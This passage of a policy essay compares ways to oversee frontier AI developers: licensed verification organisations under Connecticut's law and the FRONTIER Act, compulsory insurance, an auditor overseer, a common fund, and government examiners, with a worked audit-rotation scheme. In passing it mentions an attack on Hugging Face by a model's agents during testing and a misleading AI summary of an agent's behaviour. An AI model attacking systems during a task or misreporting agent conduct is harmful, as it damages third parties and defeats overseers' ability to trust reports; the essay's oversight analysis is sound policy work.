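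Bills based on this idea call the private regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, describes the states' progress. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. Its sponsor agreed in June to coordinate it with a second bill on outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), but SB 813 failed. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

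The essay's main objection is that developers would usually select and pay the IVOs that certify them, which would give an IVO a financial reason to lower its standards. Legal protection would make the problem worse, because a certificate that helps in court is worth more to the developer. With five approved IVOs in Connecticut, a developer could look for the most lenient one, as bond sellers did with rating agencies.

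Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model across the country, replies that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. METR's and Accenture's current arrangements lack this safeguard. The law would also set the acceptable level of risk, which addresses the complaint that companies would set their own standard.

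The weak point of licensing is that the government may not be able to tell when an IVO's work is bad. Suppose a strict IVO and a lenient one each oversee three developers for five years. Each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year under the strict IVO and a 3% chance under the lenient one. There is a 63% chance that no developer under the lenient IVO has a catastrophe in those five years, and a 54% chance that no developer under either IVO does. In that case, the government couldn't use outcomes to tell the two IVOs apart. If it waited for a catastrophe before revoking a licence, it would act too late to prevent that one. Licensing works better where failures are frequent and small, as with car repairs or food hygiene, or where the government rechecks the verifier's work.

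### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed IVO proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It had not advanced by September, according to MLex (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws such as Illinois's, but that she had not released the full text ten days later. The details here come from the July version, and the revised terms for IVOs could differ.

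One of the two separate checks the bill would create is an annual audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. It would apply to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that, over the previous three years, had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would choose the auditor, who would not need a licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result.

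Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models the company used only internally. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says this lets Congress avoid writing detailed technical standards into law. The bill's only licensed monitors would therefore mainly judge whether a company's promises were adequate, while an unlicensed auditor would be mainly responsible for checking whether the company kept them.

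An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after approving their methods and confirming their independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. IVOs would have a strong reason to report problems in writing, because an IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

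The bill would make IVOs much more powerful than today's evaluators in other ways:

- The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.
- The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have a week to report this.
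- If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

The developer would still redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether the redactions were too broad. Such a review would have helped readers of METR's report on Anthropic's pace, who had to trust what both organisations said about the missing material.

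Under the bill, a developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO, so it would keep the most important power, which is choosing its IVO from the government's list. The sections on IVOs don't set their fees, ban fees that depend on the result, or stop a developer from replacing one IVO with another. The Under Secretary could add such rules when writing the licensing regulations, and a ban on switching without good cause would be the most useful.

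In the earlier example of repeat business, a monitor with a $45 million contract had to face an expected loss of $22.5 million from a false report for honesty to pay as well as lying. If an IVO has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed and would then lose its licence, and with it every contract, it needs five contracts of that size to face the same expected loss. Few IVOs could have five such clients, because so few companies are large enough to need an IVO. Competition between IVOs, which their supporters want, would leave each with even fewer clients.

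Rechecking would help, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would be a backcheck if a different IVO did it. If backchecks doubled the chance of exposure to one in five, three clients would be enough. But the bill also reduces what an IVO could lose, because it could not be sued over a catastrophe unless someone proved that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity might attract more organisations to a risky job, but it would leave the threat of losing their licence as almost their only reason to be careful.

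An honest finding might also have little effect. A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to recommendations, but the bill contains no penalty for refusing them. The Commerce Department could require corrections through later rules. Fathom, which applauded the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, developers could refuse an IVO's recommendations, much as Boeing may refuse its compliance consultant's advice if it explains why.

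### Insurers as monitors

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. Because an insurer would have to pay for a disaster, it would have its own reasons to find out how likely one is. Each developer would choose its insurer, which would then choose and send inspectors, charge riskier developers more and perhaps refuse to cover some activities.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and its inspector estimates a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer needs to charge $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, so the insurer loses an average of $10 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee. The insurer's interest is therefore closer to the public's than the IVO's is, at least up to the policy limit. In a $100 billion catastrophe,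 the insurer would bear only 1% of the damage.

Competition could weaken inspections here too. An insurer that underprices the risk of a rare disaster will probably look profitable for years and may win clients from more careful rivals. Insurers would also have little reason to publish what they found, so the public might learn only that a developer was insured, and perhaps the price. An insurer also might not care about a broken commitment, such as a skipped test, unless it made a claim more likely.

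The market for this insurance is still immature. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that some large insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies, while start-ups compete to fill the gaps. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It proposes a national database of incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophes that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop would make cover easier to obtain, but insurers would have less of their own money at risk. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, which suggests that insurance and verification could complement each other.

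A government could act as the insurer instead. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory programme in which developers above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on the run's risk. Whoever set the fee would need to inspect the developer first, and a government agency would not have to win the developer's business. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would benefit if insurance became compulsory. He discloses this, and states in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the company did not fund that research.

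### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave auditing to private organisations but create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to pay for public assessments of the quality of each auditor's work, and governments to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

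With an overseer, the developer would still select and pay the auditor and could dismiss it, but a lenient auditor would have reason to fear the overseer. Oversight alone might make clean reports more credible, since investors responded more strongly to American companies' profit news after inspections of their auditors began. It is also one of the cheaper reforms, because an overseer could read an auditor's drafts, as New York's banking regulator did, or repeat a few tests, with far fewer people than it would need to audit every developer.

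A neutral body would need a standard for judging the monitors' work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. A common standard makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse poor terms, because it can cite the standard rather than its own preferences. But evaluators can't force a developer to accept the standard, and one that insists on it may lose the job to one that doesn't. An overseer could make the conditions binding by refusing to accredit audits that don't meet them.

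Developers might prefer to create such a body themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI has called on leading developers to work together on standards, and it supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, though not the whole bill.

The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect their plants. The institute selects the inspectors, members pay for the inspections through dues, and the industry's own insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. A plant therefore can't easily choose a more lenient inspector. However, the institute keeps its reports confidential, so the public relies mainly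 on a separate government regulator.

An industry body like this isn't fully neutral, because its members collectively gain from favourable reports. It may still be strict with a member whose accident could hurt all of them. Power companies feared such an accident after Three Mile Island, and most did not compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete, so they might worry more about revealing secrets to inspectors than about one another's accidents.

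### A common fund

A common fund could choose and pay assessors, so that no developer chooses or directly pays its own. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed such a fund, financed by leading developers, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. They note that this is comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

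An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualified as an assessor, approve testing methods and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The plan resembles the new system in Gujarat, except that Koivula and Tlaie don't call for random assignment or backchecks. It also matches Anthropic's stated view that money for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources. If the six signatories of the White House accord each paid only $10 million a year, they would raise $60 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with continuous access would cost several million dollars, so this would be enough to audit all six.

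The larger gap is that, without a law, a fund can't make a company open its records to an assessor. It also can't stop a company from leaving. If one developer disliked an assessor, it could withhold its contribution, and if several did, they could force the fund to close. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first members together and provide the initial money. This would be a quick way to start, but the forum's members are the companies under review. A law could make contributions compulsory and give the fund's assessors a right of access.

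### Government examiners

A government could also examine developers directly. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has argued that third-party audits alone are not enough. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he has already introduced a separate bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. That bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model. Government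 examiners with regular access would not have to wait for an incident that met a legal definition.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but those companies can't choose their inspectors or refuse to pay. An AI developer could likewise pay for a government examiner without having any influence over who is appointed.

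The table compares who would hold the six powers. It omits the overseer of auditors, which would supervise monitors without changing who hired them.

| Power | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Insurer's inspector | Assessor from a common fund | Government examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer, from a licensed list | Insurer, though the developer picks the insurer | Fund | Government |
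| Payment | Presumably developer, with no rules on fees yet | Developer, through its premiums | Developers jointly | Taxes, or fees set by law |
| Scope | Law and the IVO's approved plan | Insurer, for the risks it covers | Fund | Law |
| Access | Legal right | Condition of the policy | Developer's consent, unless a law requires it | Legal right |
| Publication | Developer redacts, government can review | Insurer, which has little reason to publish | Fund | Government, which may keep findings secret |
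| Dismissal | Developer can apparently switch, government can revoke the licence | Insurer | Fund | Government |

Of these designs, only the common fund and the government examiner keep the developer from choosing or dismissing its monitor. The fund needs legal powers, and the government needs a duty to publish.

### Assigning three teams to five developers

Suppose a neutral body has three evaluation teams, A, B and C, and must monitor five developers. Each developer needs a full annual audit, which takes one team four months. A different team then spends one month rechecking a random sample of the findings.

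The body draws lots to decide which developers each team monitors first. Two teams take two developers each and the third takes one, so there are 90 possible assignments. The teams switch developers after two years, which gives them time to learn how a developer works but little time to become attached to it.

| Years | Team A audits | Team B audits | Team C audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 3 and 4 | Developer 5 |
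| 3–4 | Developer 5 | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 3 and 4 |
| 5–6 | Developers 3 and 4 | Developer 5 | Developers 1 and 2 |

Team B rechecks Team A's work, Team C rechecks Team B's, and Team A rechecks Team C's. No two teams check each other, so they can't trade leniency. The team that rechecks the work at a developer also takes over there next, so it starts with some knowledge of the company and has a reason to expose the previous team's mistakes before it becomes responsible for them.

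The body should choose which claims to recheck only after the auditing team has filed its report. In the earlier example, rechecking 10 claims out of 50 gave a 69% chance of catching an auditor who had misreported five. If the auditor misreported five claims in each of two years, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 90%.

In the first year, the audits and backchecks take 25 of the 36 available months of team time. The teams could spend the other 11 months on incidents, such as another attack by a developer's agents. If each team has ten people, and each person costs $1 million a year including computing power, the scheme costs $30 million a year. Five developers paying Koivula and Tlaie's lowest contribution would provide $50 million.

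A small system like the one in the example would also be fragile. If the body dismissed Team C for careless work, the other two teams would have 24 months available for 25 months of work, and they would have to check each other. The body might keep a poor team because it couldn't manage without it. If a conflict of interest kept Team A from working on Developer 3, Teams B and C would have to divide all six years there between them. It would be better to exclude the individuals with the conflict than the whole team.

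Each developer would also see its main auditors for only four months a year, and it could release several models in the other eight. Splitting the four months into two equal visits would shorten the gaps between visits without adding work. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring between visits and audit findings that expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

### Too few qualified people

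Thirty evaluators would be more than METR's entire technical staff of about 25. The Amuse on X newsletter warns that if only a few organisations qualify, waiting for an assessment could keep new companies out of the market as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by exempting smaller developers from the duty to retain an IVO. For other developers, the duty would begin only a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. Developers would therefore not have to hire monitors that don't exist, but the duty would never begin if nobody got a licence.

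One response is to make better use of scarce specialists. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could subcontract part of its work to a specialist organisation, as long as the IVO remained responsible for the result. A biologist could then test models for several IVOs without working permanently for any of them. Accountants and former bank examiners could do much of the work on governance and record-keeping.

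More people won't help if nobody knows how to measure the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even Fathom, which wants a market of verifiers, concedes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". A neutral body could fund better tests, but for now it would have to appoint people who use much the same methods as METR and Apollo. Compulsory audits could reasonably start with checks on whether a company followed its own procedures, because these depend less on new science.

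### Evaluators who own shares

Many of the best evaluators used to work at AI companies, and some still own shares in them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 1%, and much more if the report delayed an important release.

Keeping evaluators away from a former employer whose shares they own isn't enough, because someone who owns OpenAI shares may also gain when a harsh report damages Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require compliance audits to disclose conflicts among the people who worked on them, but its ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organisation and the developer. A stricter rule would make evaluators sell whatever shares they can before joining, and allow those who still hold some to do only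 narrow technical tasks. That would shrink an already small pool of candidates, so the neutral body might have to compensate good ones for selling early.

### Leaks

Rotating audit teams could unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another. In the example, every team would have audited all five developers after six years. Companies have objected to sharing less than that. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act.

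Most of the available precautions work regardless of who appoints the monitor. Under the July bill, a developer could require its compliance auditor to read documents on its premises, and could restrict note-taking and copying. Reports that IVOs gave to the Commerce Department would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, or having AI summarise it. Using AI summaries would need care, since the AI summary of one agent's behaviour in the Hugging Face inquiry was misleading.

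An appointed monitor may be safer, because a neutral body could set one security standard, inspect for compliance and ban anyone who broke the rules from the whole industry. A thief who broke into one monitoring team's computers could still reach several developers' secrets at once. Keeping each developer's material on its own premises would reduce that risk, but it would also give the developer more control over the records.

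### Capture and politics

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs. The department also promotes American business, so its leaders might be reluctant to license a verifier that could slow the country's most valuable companies. State bank examiners showed a similar reluctance when the local economy was weak. An administration hostile to a particular company could license only verifiers likely to cause that company trouble.

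Some parts of the bill would make this harder to hide. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could request the reports, and they could sue developers that broke the rules. They would be a useful second check if the federal government lost interest, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their suits.

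Dividing the powers among several bodies could offer more protection. A fund with compulsory contributions could pay the monitors, a lottery could assign them, and a regulator could set their scope and enforce their access. A separate overseer could recheck their work and hear complaints about redactions. Anyone who wanted a favourable report would have to influence several bodies. Disagreements between the bodies could cause delays, so the monitor would need the right to publish an urgent warning without waiting for all of them.
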